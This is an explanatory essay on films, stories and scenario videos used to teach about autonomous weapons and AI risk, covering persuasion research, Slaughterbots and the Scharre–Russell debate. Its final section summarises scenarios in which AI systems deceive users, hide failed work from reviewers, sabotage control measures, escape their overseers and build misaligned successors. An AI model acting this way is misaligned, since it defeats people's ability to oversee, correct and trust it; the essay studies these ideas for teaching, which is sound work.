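# Films, short fiction and scenario videos in teaching about AI risk and autonomous weapons

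## What these films and stories are, and how their effects are measured

Teachers, campaigners and researchers use films, short stories and online videos to explain two dangers that most people have never experienced firsthand: weapons that choose and attack their own targets, and AI systems that escape human control. The makers of these works include film studios, pressure groups, and forecasters who think their stories could come true. Much of the relevant evidence on whether such works teach anything or change anyone's mind comes from psychology and communication research on quite different subjects.

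In a typical lesson, a class of sixteen-year-olds might watch an eight-minute film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down and kill them, and the teacher then leads a discussion. A set of lecture slides on killer robots from Simon Fraser University (2022) ends with a link to a 22-minute video. Lesson Planet's *The Threat of AI Weapons* (2018), a teachers' guide to a ten-minute video, suggests that students discuss whether the video is propaganda.

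By the end of the lesson, some students may want to find out more, and some may have learned something new or come to believe something false. Several may now favour a ban, and one might even write to a politician about it. A show of hands would not distinguish between these effects.

### Two dangers and five kinds of material

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", though they need not look like walking machines. Many US naval ships carry guns that shoot down incoming fire, a type of weapon that has been at sea for decades. NIEonline's *The complex debate over killer robots continues* (2018), a classroom news exercise, lists these guns among the autonomous weapons already in the field. The campaigners' objection is narrower than the term "killer robot" suggests. Cussins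 (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who does not object to military autonomy in general but wants to stop the automation of "selecting targets and applying violent force without human deliberation".

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Suppose a company hands its research to an AI system whose aims differ slightly from those its engineers intended. Before anybody notices, the system copies itself to computers that nobody can switch off, and it keeps gathering money and machines until no government can overrule it. A teacher can show footage of a naval gun, but nobody can film a permanent loss of control before it happens, so a lesson on it has to rely on argument, analogy and story.

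These works fall into five kinds. Entertainment fiction is made mainly to hold an audience; *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network turns on humanity, is probably the best-known example. An advocacy film is made by a campaign or institute to win support for a policy. A coalition of AI researchers and campaign groups made *Slaughterbots* (2017) to support a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states still have no mandate to negotiate one. A documentary presents real people and events, as *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023) does with interviews and footage from weapons developers. A written scenario is a dated or step-by-step story of how a possible future could come about, and it is offered as plausible, not only as entertainment; *AI 2027* (2025) is the one readers are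 most likely to have come across. A scenario video dramatises or narrates such a story, as *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, does for *AI 2027*.

The categories overlap. *Immoral Code* (2022), made by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, is both a documentary and an advocacy film. The categories still matter because they affect what a viewer can fairly conclude. A documentary is some evidence that the events it shows happened, a scenario is evidence only that its authors find a sequence of events believable, and a fictional film such as *The Terminator* is not evidence about computer networks.

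### Interest, knowledge, attitude and action

An evaluation needs to measure four outcomes separately: interest (wanting to learn more), knowledge (knowing more that is true), attitude (judging differently) and action (behaving differently). A film can change some of these without changing the others. Suppose that before the film a student, Hanne, has no curiosity about military technology and no opinion on a ban on autonomous weapons, and scores seven out of ten on a short quiz. Afterwards she reads about drones, so her interest has risen, and she tells her friends that a ban is urgent, so her attitude has changed. But she now scores six on the same quiz, because she thinks the fictional arms company in the film is real, and she signs no petition and joins no group. If the teacher asks only whether she found the film gripping, the lesson will look successful despite her lower score and lack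 of action.

Research on persuasion does not always show what people learned from a story, because a change in belief is not the same as a gain in knowledge. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 randomised comparisons that tested stories on film, television and radio. Its main analysis generally counted a change as positive when it went the way the message intended, so a false belief would count as a success if the story was meant to plant it. The review also excluded studies of how much viewers enjoyed a story and of classroom learning, which is what a teacher most wants to know about.

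Teaching succeeds when a student can state and weigh the arguments on a question, whereas persuasion succeeds when the student moves toward a view. Some lessons on autonomous weapons aim to teach. *The Ethics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Grant, 2023), a module for Harvard computer science students, presents arguments for and against on whether the weapons would reduce loss of life and whether they would violate ethical norms about how people make life-and-death decisions in combat. In *How is AI reshaping warfare?*, a 75-minute lesson plan by Mah, students hear a podcast about Ukraine's use of AI, take a position on the proper limits and defend it with evidence. Either lesson could succeed without changing a student's opinion.

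An eight-minute advocacy film showing drones killing people may persuade a viewer to support a ban without addressing whether a ban would work or why an army might want the weapon. Discussion notes from Clark University explain part of the appeal by pointing out that an autonomous drone can decide faster than a human pilot and can resist electronic jamming. A student may feel strongly after watching the film but be unable to weigh that argument because she has never heard it.

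Fiction can also persuade people of untrue things. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, repeated an earlier experiment three times. Students read stories whose characters made weak, unsupported assertions in conversation, and each time the readers became more willing to accept those assertions. The original experimenters had found this even for blatantly false assertions.

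### Narrative transportation

The best-known explanation for results like these is narrative transportation, meaning absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the story's events. They contrasted it with weighing arguments, in which a person tests a message against other knowledge and opinions. On their account, an absorbed reader temporarily loses track of real-world facts that contradict the story and is less inclined to argue back. The events also feel more like first-hand experience, and the reader grows attached to the characters and gives their views more weight.

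To measure absorption, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rate from 1 to 7. Their first three experiments used a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall. Students who scored high on absorption tended to give answers that fitted the story, for instance that such violence is common or that the world is unjust. This pattern was clear when the three experiments were combined but less consistent within each one. In the second experiment, they also asked students to go back and circle any "false notes", meaning passages that seemed false. Highly absorbed readers circled about 4 on average, and the others between 10 and 11.

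Green and Brock told some students that the story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. The label made little difference to absorption or belief, a result that bears directly on films that mix fact and invention. Many students could not remember the label afterwards, which weakens the finding. But the result was the same in a fourth experiment, where students had to confirm before reading that they understood whether the story was fact or fiction.

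Green and Brock acknowledged that their first three experiments don't show that absorption causes belief. People who already think the world is violent may find a murder story more absorbing. The fourth experiment addressed this with a story about a starving boy and his dog adrift on the ice, neither of whom will kill the other for food. Some students read it as they would any story, while others had to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old, which was meant to make them less absorbed. The second group scored 59.0 for absorption, compared with 63.8 for the first, on a scale from 15 to 105. They also agreed less with the beliefs about loyalty and friendship that the story implies, scoring 4.65 compared with 4.86 on a 7-point scale.

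This result supports the theory, but only modestly. Similar instructions had failed to change absorption reliably in two of the earlier experiments. The participants who hunted for words also remembered the story slightly less well, and when Green and Brock controlled for scores on a true-or-false memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. The experiment also used a three-page story about friendship, which is very different from a film about weapons policy.

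Later work supports the account well on whether stories shift views, but it is much less clear that they do so better than plain argument. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found small positive links between exposure to a story and beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour that agreed with it. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies and found an advantage for stories on attitudes and intentions but none on beliefs. Xu (2022) compared stories with statistics across 65 pairs of messages and found practically no difference. In the smaller set of direct comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues collected, stories did somewhat better on average, but not reliably.

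Oschatz and Marker found that absorption helped to explain the immediate advantage of stories in their data. The evidence hardest to reconcile with that explanation comes from *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021), which gave three groups of Americans the same two texts on childcare policy, a story about a struggling couple and a plain argument. The story absorbed an online convenience sample more than the argument did, but it absorbed a large national sample slightly less, and there was no difference among state legislators. The story still persuaded people in the national sample who had opposed the policies, so something other than absorption must have persuaded them. One possible explanation is that stories are easier to read, which *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021) proposes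 based on an experiment with 554 people.

*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) also revises Green's earlier account. It treats absorption as rising and falling during a story, and cites work in which more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. This fits poorly with the original idea that readers leave the world behind. The safest conclusion is that people who are absorbed in a story tend to agree with it, and that absorption probably causes some of the agreement. A film will not necessarily absorb a given class. If absorption does suspend criticism, students can return to it in the discussion afterwards.

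### Three ways to measure an effect

Researchers usually express the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose half a class rates its support for a ban at 3 on a 7-point scale and the other half rates it at 5. The average is 4 and every answer lies one point away from it, so the SD is 1. If a film raises the average to 4.3, the effect is 0.3 divided by 1, or 0.3 SD. In a more divided class, where half answer 2 and half answer 6, the SD is 2 and the same rise is only 0.15 SD. In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, the two groups differed by 0.21 points and the SD was about 0.62, an effect of about a third of an SD. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average student who read normally would score above about 63 per cent of the students who hunted for words.

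In a viewer survey, researchers ask people what they watch and what they think, usually on a single occasion. With a good sample, they can learn how common an opinion is and whether regular viewers of science fiction hold it more often than other people. They cannot tell whether the viewing caused the opinion. People who already like new technology may choose science fiction, and younger people may both watch more of it and worry less. Researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, such as age and education.

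A before-and-after study follows the same people across a viewing, so it can show how much their answers changed, but it does not easily show why. In the class with the drone film, the teacher's remarks, that week's news or seeing the same quiz a second time might have caused the change. Another possible cause is the demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. If ten students out of thirty sense what the teacher wants and each mark their support one point higher, the class average rises by 0.33 points although nobody has changed their mind. With an SD of 1, that equals the effect in Green and Brock's experiment. Putting time between the two sets of questions makes the purpose harder to guess. Green and Brock did this in a small side study, where 50 students gave their opinions in a general testing session five to nine weeks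 before they read the murder story. Those earlier opinions did not predict who became absorbed, which counts against the idea that the story only gripped people who already agreed with it.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees what. The groups then differ at the outset only by luck, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in outcomes to the materials. Comparing the film with no material measures the effect of seeing it at all, so researchers who want to know what the story form adds need to give the other group a text with the same facts. Randomising does not remove demand effects, since people who have just watched a film about drones killing a crowd can guess what the next question is about. It also does not make the setting lifelike, and Rahmani and colleagues found average effects of about 0.32 SD in laboratories and 0.11 SD in field studies. Schools find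 it easier to assign whole classes than single students. If one class is assigned at random to see the film and another to read the text, the difference between them may be due to the teacher or the time of day, even if both classes are large.

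## What films about autonomous weapons show and leave out

The best-known films about autonomous weapons show small flying machines that hunt down individual people, usually in peaceful cities. But some of the longest-serving autonomous weapons are ships' guns, and people still pilot most of the small armed drones in current wars. A student who knew the subject only from films would probably not guess either fact.

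### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots* lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and opens with a product launch. The head of StratoEnergetics, a fictional arms company, shows a live audience a palm-sized drone. It performs some tricks, then blows open a mannequin's head. He says that nuclear weapons are now obsolete and that $25 million buys enough of these "unstoppable" drones to kill half a city.

In the news reports that follow, unknown attackers have used the drones to kill members of the US Congress from one party, and armed police patrol deserted streets. The drones then attack students. The attackers, still unidentified, have picked out young activists from their online activity.

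For the last forty seconds, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, speaks to the viewer. He says the film is "more than just speculation" because it combines technologies that already exist. He adds that AI could greatly benefit humanity, even in defence, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. He ends by warning that time to prevent this is running out.

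Russell came up with the idea for *Slaughterbots*. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described meeting a senior US defence official who assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried instead that a few people could launch any number of autonomous weapons, whereas an attacker needs a thousand people to launch a thousand weapons if each requires its own operator. In the film, the danger comes from the people who send the weapons, which never rebel.

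Russell wrote a one-page outline. The production company, Space Digital, replaced most of it and came up with the product launch. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, paid for the film.

Russell presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during a UN meeting of a new group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Cussins reports that more than 70 countries took part in the meeting. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The film's makers wanted a treaty ban on autonomous weapons but saw other military uses for AI. Russell told Crowder that AI could help with surveillance, logistics and missile defence.

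The film looks real enough to mislead an attentive viewer. Crowder assumed the opening demonstration used a remote-controlled drone until Russell explained that even the drone in the executive's hand was computer-generated.

### A sequel, a television episode and a documentary

The institute released the sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* (2021), shortly before another UN meeting in Geneva. It shows more attacks on civilians, in a future where any group that wants to kill a particular person or population can use these weapons. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, the institute's own announcement, says that the film also offers a way to prevent this future. The film's proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons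 and would still allow a ship's anti-missile gun.

Jones also responds to critics who called the first film unrealistic, saying that armed forces have since used "slaughterbots" on the battlefield. This claim is exaggerated if the word means the kind of weapon shown in the 2017 film. Longreads notes that it is difficult to prove that no human was involved at any point in an attack, and describes the weapons that followed the film as semi-autonomous.

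The killing machines in "Hated in the Nation" (2016), an 89-minute episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, are robotic insects built by a company called Granular to replace extinct bees, not military weapons. The British government funds them on condition that it can secretly use them for surveillance. Two detectives investigating the deaths of people who had attracted hatred online discover that a former Granular employee, Garrett Scholes, has taken control of the insects. He has set up a game in which the public names a victim each day with the hashtag #DeathTo, and the insects find that person by facial recognition. The detectives later realise that Scholes's real targets are the people who used the hashtag. An official shuts the system down over one detective's objection, which sets off a final attack that kills 387,036 people.

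The story is mainly about online shaming and government surveillance. It is relevant to autonomous weapons because it shows how someone might use a civilian system to kill, and how hard it can be to say who is responsible when thousands of people each contribute a little. But it has almost nothing about what armies use or what a treaty might ban.

*Immoral Code* (2022) makes a moral case without a story about a future attack. The 23-minute documentary, directed by Matthew Harmer for Stop Killer Robots, combines expert interviews with what its makers call a "social study". Short of the Week's article on the film describes how this works. Ordinary people, some with a friend or relative, answer increasingly difficult moral questions on a computer screen, roughly as an algorithm might work through a decision. The film shows them hesitating and explaining themselves. Viewers can try to answer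 too, and the difficulty they have supports the film's argument that nobody could write such judgements into software.

On its page for *Immoral Code*, Stop Killer Robots adds that these weapons reduce people to data points and could repeat the biases already found in facial recognition, and asks visitors to sign a petition. The social study is good evidence that decisions about killing are hard, but weaker evidence about machines. A real weapon might have a much simpler task, such as recognising a missile, and people's difficulty in stating a rule does not show how well they would behave in combat.

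### Scharre's objections and the replies

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, attacked *Slaughterbots* in a December 2017 essay. He thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, introduces the essay in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces long passages of their reply.

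Scharre did not dispute that the basic technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes four assumptions he found questionable or fanciful: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks. In a later essay, which CNAS (2018) excerpts, he wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because they expect different things of governments and other institutions.

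Asked whether governments would build such weapons, Russell and his co-authors answered that lethal small drones were already in mass production. They named the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone that still needed a radio link to an operator, and pointed out that the US Defense Department was working on drones that could operate with only occasional contact. In 2016 the US Air Force had also released 103 unarmed micro-drones from three fighter aircraft. Russell and his co-authors expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller and cheaper, and production to rise dramatically once one operator could launch thousands.

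Russell's side was right about where the technology was heading, but so far Scharre has been right that governments would not use it in the way the film imagines. At the UN in November 2026, more than 100 states pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East (Mills, 2026, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*). But "AI-powered" covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets. Choussat (2026) found that people still pilot most small drones in war and hand over only the last part of an attack to an AI targeting system. Earlier reports of swarms also need care. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the drones that flew in formation over Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought, followed programmed instructions or remote control and did not communicate with one another.

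In the film, a voice warns that the drones "cannot be stopped". Scharre called this helplessness a "farce". He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones. Even chicken wire, he wrote, would stop the ones in the film. He said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that a growing threat would also give more people a reason to invest in defences.

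Russell and his co-authors replied with an example from the Second World War. Britain urgently needed a defence against German bombers during the Blitz, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, lower than at the start. In the earlier interview, Crowder had asked Russell whether the executive's boast was just salesmanship. "Well, of course, he would say that," Russell answered, but he knew of no effective countermeasure. Using drones to fight drones would mean having them ready almost everywhere somebody might attack.

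Scharre was right to reject the claim that nothing can stop drones. Drones in current wars face decoys, camouflage and defences built against them, which are among the reasons Choussat gives for keeping human pilots. But the film is about a university that doesn't expect an attack, and such a target is harder to protect than an army that does. Protecting a whole city cheaply is a much harder problem, and battlefield experience does not show that anybody has solved it. The Blitz comparison is also limited, since it covers only nine months of one campaign.

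Scharre thought that governments could keep advanced weapons out of terrorists' hands, but that nobody could prevent people from turning hobby drones into crude weapons. Russell and his co-authors worried more about mass production, which they expected to make autonomous drones cheaper than assault rifles and usable without trained soldiers. They argued that an armed group could then attack on a scale that only states can manage today, without the treaties and trade that restrain most states.

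In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre cited an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and another on an oil tanker with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but thought armed groups were unlikely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. No armed group is known to have launched an attack like those in *Slaughterbots*, which fits Scharre's forecast. However, Russell's warning was about a world with an open market in these weapons, and that market has not developed.

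Scharre doubted that a ban would apply to the film's weapons, because they are "fairly discriminate". The law of war forbids weapons that by their nature cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but the film's drones kill only the people their owners choose, so a treaty against indiscriminate weapons might not cover them. He added that no ban would stop terrorists from making crude weapons of their own.

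The best answer to the problem of coverage is to define the ban by what the weapons target. Russell told Crowder that a treaty might prohibit only anti-personnel weapons and still allow autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat. Such a ban, which the sequel also advocates, would cover the film's drones however accurate they were. Russell (2022) later called the campaign's early focus on accidental attacks on civilians a strategic mistake. Unlike an objection based on accidents, one based on scale does not weaken as the machines improve.

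Scharre doubted that a ban would work, but Russell and his co-authors considered his doubts "inconsistent with the historical record". Russell's main example was the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that chemical weapons need little technology, but that the treaty has kept countries from mass-producing them and that states that use small amounts face severe consequences. He accepted that small groups would make a few autonomous drones, but argued that a group with only a few dozen could just as well pilot them by hand. The two men therefore agreed that a treaty could not prevent small attacks, but disagreed about whether it could prevent large ones.

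Nobody can test that yet, because there is no treaty. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva for a review conference. Fifty states had called for a strict mandate to negotiate, and an Ireland-led group had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes *Guardian* reporting. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The United States preferred voluntary rules.

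The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision, which still stood in early December 2026. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and JURIST reports that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as significant progress after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate. In 2017 Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even and named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct one. Those ten years end in 2027, before the drafting period does.

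### What the films leave out

The largest omission is weapons that attack objects, such as the anti-missile guns on warships. Other systems look for vehicles. The US Army's ATLAS project, for example, set out to help human gunners in armoured vehicles, and Russell criticised it because he thought the technology could easily replace them. But he told Breaking Defense that he was not too worried about autonomous tanks, which he saw as weapons for wars between major powers. In line with that view, his film shows the type of autonomous weapon he considers most dangerous, but it doesn't tell viewers that other types exist.

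The films also present autonomy as all or nothing. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces are automating separate tasks one at a time, including finding targets, processing information about them and presenting it to the people who decide. A person may therefore approve each attack but depend on a machine for everything they know about it. Longreads cites an investigation into Lavender, a data system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to choose human targets with "little human oversight". Whether Lavender counts as part of an autonomous weapon depends on what the people using it did. None of these films prepares a viewer to discuss it, although it raises the question of human control more sharply than a drone that acts alone.

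Soldiers and commanders are largely missing too. *Slaughterbots* shows a salesman, some victims and an unnamed attacker. In reality, people test a weapon, decide where and when to use it, and may have to answer for what it does. US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Critics can reasonably call that wording vague, but students need to have heard of it before they can ask what "appropriate" should mean. *Immoral Code* uses a computer screen in place of a chain of command. The reviewer at Short of the Week admired how the design and camera angles make the screen menacing. This gives the film an opponent, but it also draws attention away from the officers who would set the limits.

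The fiction rarely shows autonomous weapons making mistakes. The drones in *Slaughterbots* and the insects in "Hated in the Nation" find their targets, which makes them frightening but obscures one of the oldest objections to such weapons. According to Russell, a 2013 UN report warned that autonomous weapons might attack civilians by accident, and a report by Human Rights Watch gave the example of children playing with toy guns. Stop Killer Robots raises error and bias in its material on *Immoral Code*, but students who watch only *Slaughterbots* could conclude that the machines are dangerous because they are so accurate.

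The fictional attacks raise no difficult question about the law of war, because murdering legislators and students is plainly a crime. The real disputes concern military targets. The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that attacks tanks, and it finds one parked beside a full hospital. The tank is a military object, so attacking it could satisfy distinction. Proportionality depends on how many patients would probably die and how much the tank matters to the battle at that moment. A commander who launched the weapon two hours earlier may know neither. One possible answer is to limit where and for how long the weapon can operate, so that the commander can make the judgement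 in advance. JURIST reports that at the 2026 conference Russia maintained that existing law already governs such weapons, while most participating governments said that it was not designed for automated targeting decisions.

The films give little or no room to the argument that autonomy might save lives, although the Harvard module for computer science students includes it. Soldiers make mistakes when they are tired or afraid, and some commit crimes out of anger. Machines do not have these weaknesses, though they have others. The legal scholar Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the answer depends on results, so it must come from evidence about how people and machines perform. He suspects that one of his critics rejects the comparison itself, in which case better performance by machines would not change her mind. Scharre,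 in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'*, makes a case for military robots but wants people to stay involved in decisions to kill as far as feasible.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this argument relates to Russell's. Suppose human crews wrongly kill civilians in 8 of every 100 attacks and autonomous weapons do so in 5. If the number of attacks stays at 100, autonomous weapons wrongly kill civilians in 3 fewer attacks. But if they are so cheap that an army attacks 1,000 targets instead, the number of wrongful attacks rises from 8 to 50. Supporters of autonomy usually focus on the error rate. Students need to consider both the error rate and the number of attacks to judge the question, but *Slaughterbots* covers only the number of attacks.

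*Slaughterbots* is eight minutes long, and Russell wanted it to explain a single danger that officials had misunderstood. Viewers can mistake its one example for the whole category of autonomous weapons. Suppose a teacher shows the film and then asks which of three weapons are autonomous: a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, a small drone that a soldier steers into a trench by video, and the film's StratoEnergetics drone. The gun and the StratoEnergetics drone are autonomous, but students who go by appearance will choose the two drones. Russell told Crowder that even the film's makers kept saying "drones" during production, although they knew the word meant an aircraft with a remote pilot.

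## What films and stories about AI risk show and leave out

For decades, films about humanity losing control to AI have typically shown a machine that becomes conscious, turns against people and attacks them. Researchers worry about capable software, perhaps with no body or feelings, that pursues an aim its makers did not intend. This is harder to film, but several writers and film-makers have recently tried to tell that story.

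### Hollywood's machines

In *The Terminator*, a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, treats all humans as a threat and sends a killer with a metal skeleton and a man's face. Anna Mazgal of Wikimedia Europe thinks Western culture expects something like this. In a commentary in *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), she writes that in our stories machines must at some point overtake people in intelligence and begin to dominate them.

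Content analyses, which record what each work in a set contains, show that works about AI express other fears besides rebellion. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will rise up against them. They also fear that people will lose their humanity in pursuit of longer lives, become useless once machines do the work, and stop needing one another. *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, is about the last of these fears and contains no attack.

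Bieńko and colleagues, students at SWPS University in Warsaw, came closer to a count. They watched 51 films and 22 series or single episodes from 1927 to 2022 and noted the themes they saw. Their chart has 113 entries for humanisation, which covers machines with human bodies or feelings, but only 23 for cooperation and conflict combined. A film can have several entries, so the chart does not show what share of films include an uprising. The students chose mostly popular titles, all of them Western, and did not aim for a representative sample. They also started with a list of questions that included emotional bonds between people and machines, so they were likely to find examples.

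Even so, the gap is wide, and it fits what Cave, Dihal and others described in a 2018 report for the Royal Society, a tendency to imagine intelligent machines in human form. The two findings are not fully independent, because the students took some of their categories from that report. The human shape is therefore better documented than the attack. It can mislead viewers about where to look for danger, because a dangerous system running in a data centre has no face and may respond politely.

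Some horror films reflect researchers' worries about AI more closely than their marketing suggests. In *M3GAN*, an engineer builds a robot doll to protect her niece, and it becomes a killer. Williams, Kearns and Owens, in *M3GAN 2.0*, call this an "overzealous attempt" to protect the girl. The instruction was sensible, but nobody had set its limits. Viewers may well remember the doll better than this fault. In the sequel, M3GAN sacrifices herself to defeat a worse robot, and the engineer tells policymakers that people must teach AI by good example. Williams and colleagues welcome the film as a way into public debate about regulation. But its explanation of the risk leaves out the hard part, which is that nobody can be sure what a system learns from good examples.

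### An aim that nobody chose

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues explain in *AI 2027* that a company writes a document of goals and rules and trains an AI model to follow it, rather than writing the model's aims into its code. The company cannot look inside the model to check whether the training worked, so it can only watch what the model does. Suppose a company rewards an AI research assistant whenever a reviewer likes its report. The assistant earns a reward for good work, but also for hiding a failed experiment well enough that the reviewer misses it. After training, it may be honest, or it may be honest only about things that somebody can check, and it would behave the same way in either case as long as people check its work.

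The difference starts to matter when the system has more power or less supervision. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and less interference, so a system could work against the people who might switch it off even if it bore them no ill will.

The animated film *That Alien Message* has no villain and puts humans in the AI's position. People decode a message in the changing brightness of the stars and realise that they live in a simulation run by less intelligent beings. Over what feels to them like millions of years, they study these beings, exploit weaknesses in their systems to build self-replicating machines, and escape. The film makes it easy to see how speed and intelligence could defeat whoever owns the computer. It doesn't have to explain why the captives want to escape, because any viewer would want the same, but people dispute whether an AI would want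 to escape.

### *AI 2027* and its video version

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. One of them, Eli Lifland, described the plot in a podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, so a week and a half's progress takes one week. In early 2027, when the systems are close to fully automating programming, China steals one of them and the race becomes closer. Each generation then helps to build a better one. Within about a year the company has superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every mental task.

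The models at first flatter their users and later deceive them deliberately. OpenBrain's researchers see signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. Companies and governments come to rely on the new system because it is useful, and robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AIs into one that both sides can trust, unaware that neither AI shares human aims. In 2030 the merged system kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer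 design, which works, although nobody involved could be confident that it would.

Agent-4 never escapes from the company, which is unusual for a story of this kind. Lifland explains that the leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an AI that escaped would soon fall behind those still inside. Somebody might also notice it and raise the alarm. If it stays, it can gain influence over the company and then the government.

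The argument depends on the step where Agent-4 builds its successor. Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the killing. Filan asked why Agent-4 succeeds more or less at the first attempt when people find it so hard to give an AI the aims they want. Lifland answered that Agent-4 slows progress a little to gain time, and that it puts perhaps a thousand times as much effective thinking into the problem as human researchers would. He added that passing on existing aims might be easier than instilling different ones, but said he was "pretty uncertain" about the proposed mechanisms. His more confident answer is therefore the one about time and thinking, which helps only if more effort can solve the problem.

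To make the story concrete, the team had to choose details they thought unlikely. Lifland recalled giving Agent-4's particular aims a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He puts the chance that an AI with the wrong aims would kill all humans at less than half, because it would give up so little by keeping them alive. OpenBrain has a clear lead over other American companies because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, when work on the scenario began. Lifland now expects a closer race, but changing OpenBrain's lead would have affected the whole plot. Steven Veld later wrote an alternative with several rival systems, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

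The story gives little space to slower harms. In late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest in Washington, but the plot soon turns to the next model. Institutions do respond, though competition with China pushes them to hurry. The story shows few of the ordinary obstacles found in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank. In one of these, companies need years to fit AI into complicated work because they have to adapt it, review its security and train their staff. Investors lose enthusiasm before the promised transformation arrives.

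The team also struggled to write a future that goes well. They tried to write an ending in which people had plenty of time to solve the technical problem, but could not make the international politics believable. They tried again in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it is a proposal and not a prediction. A class that reads both works will see at least one future that people might want.

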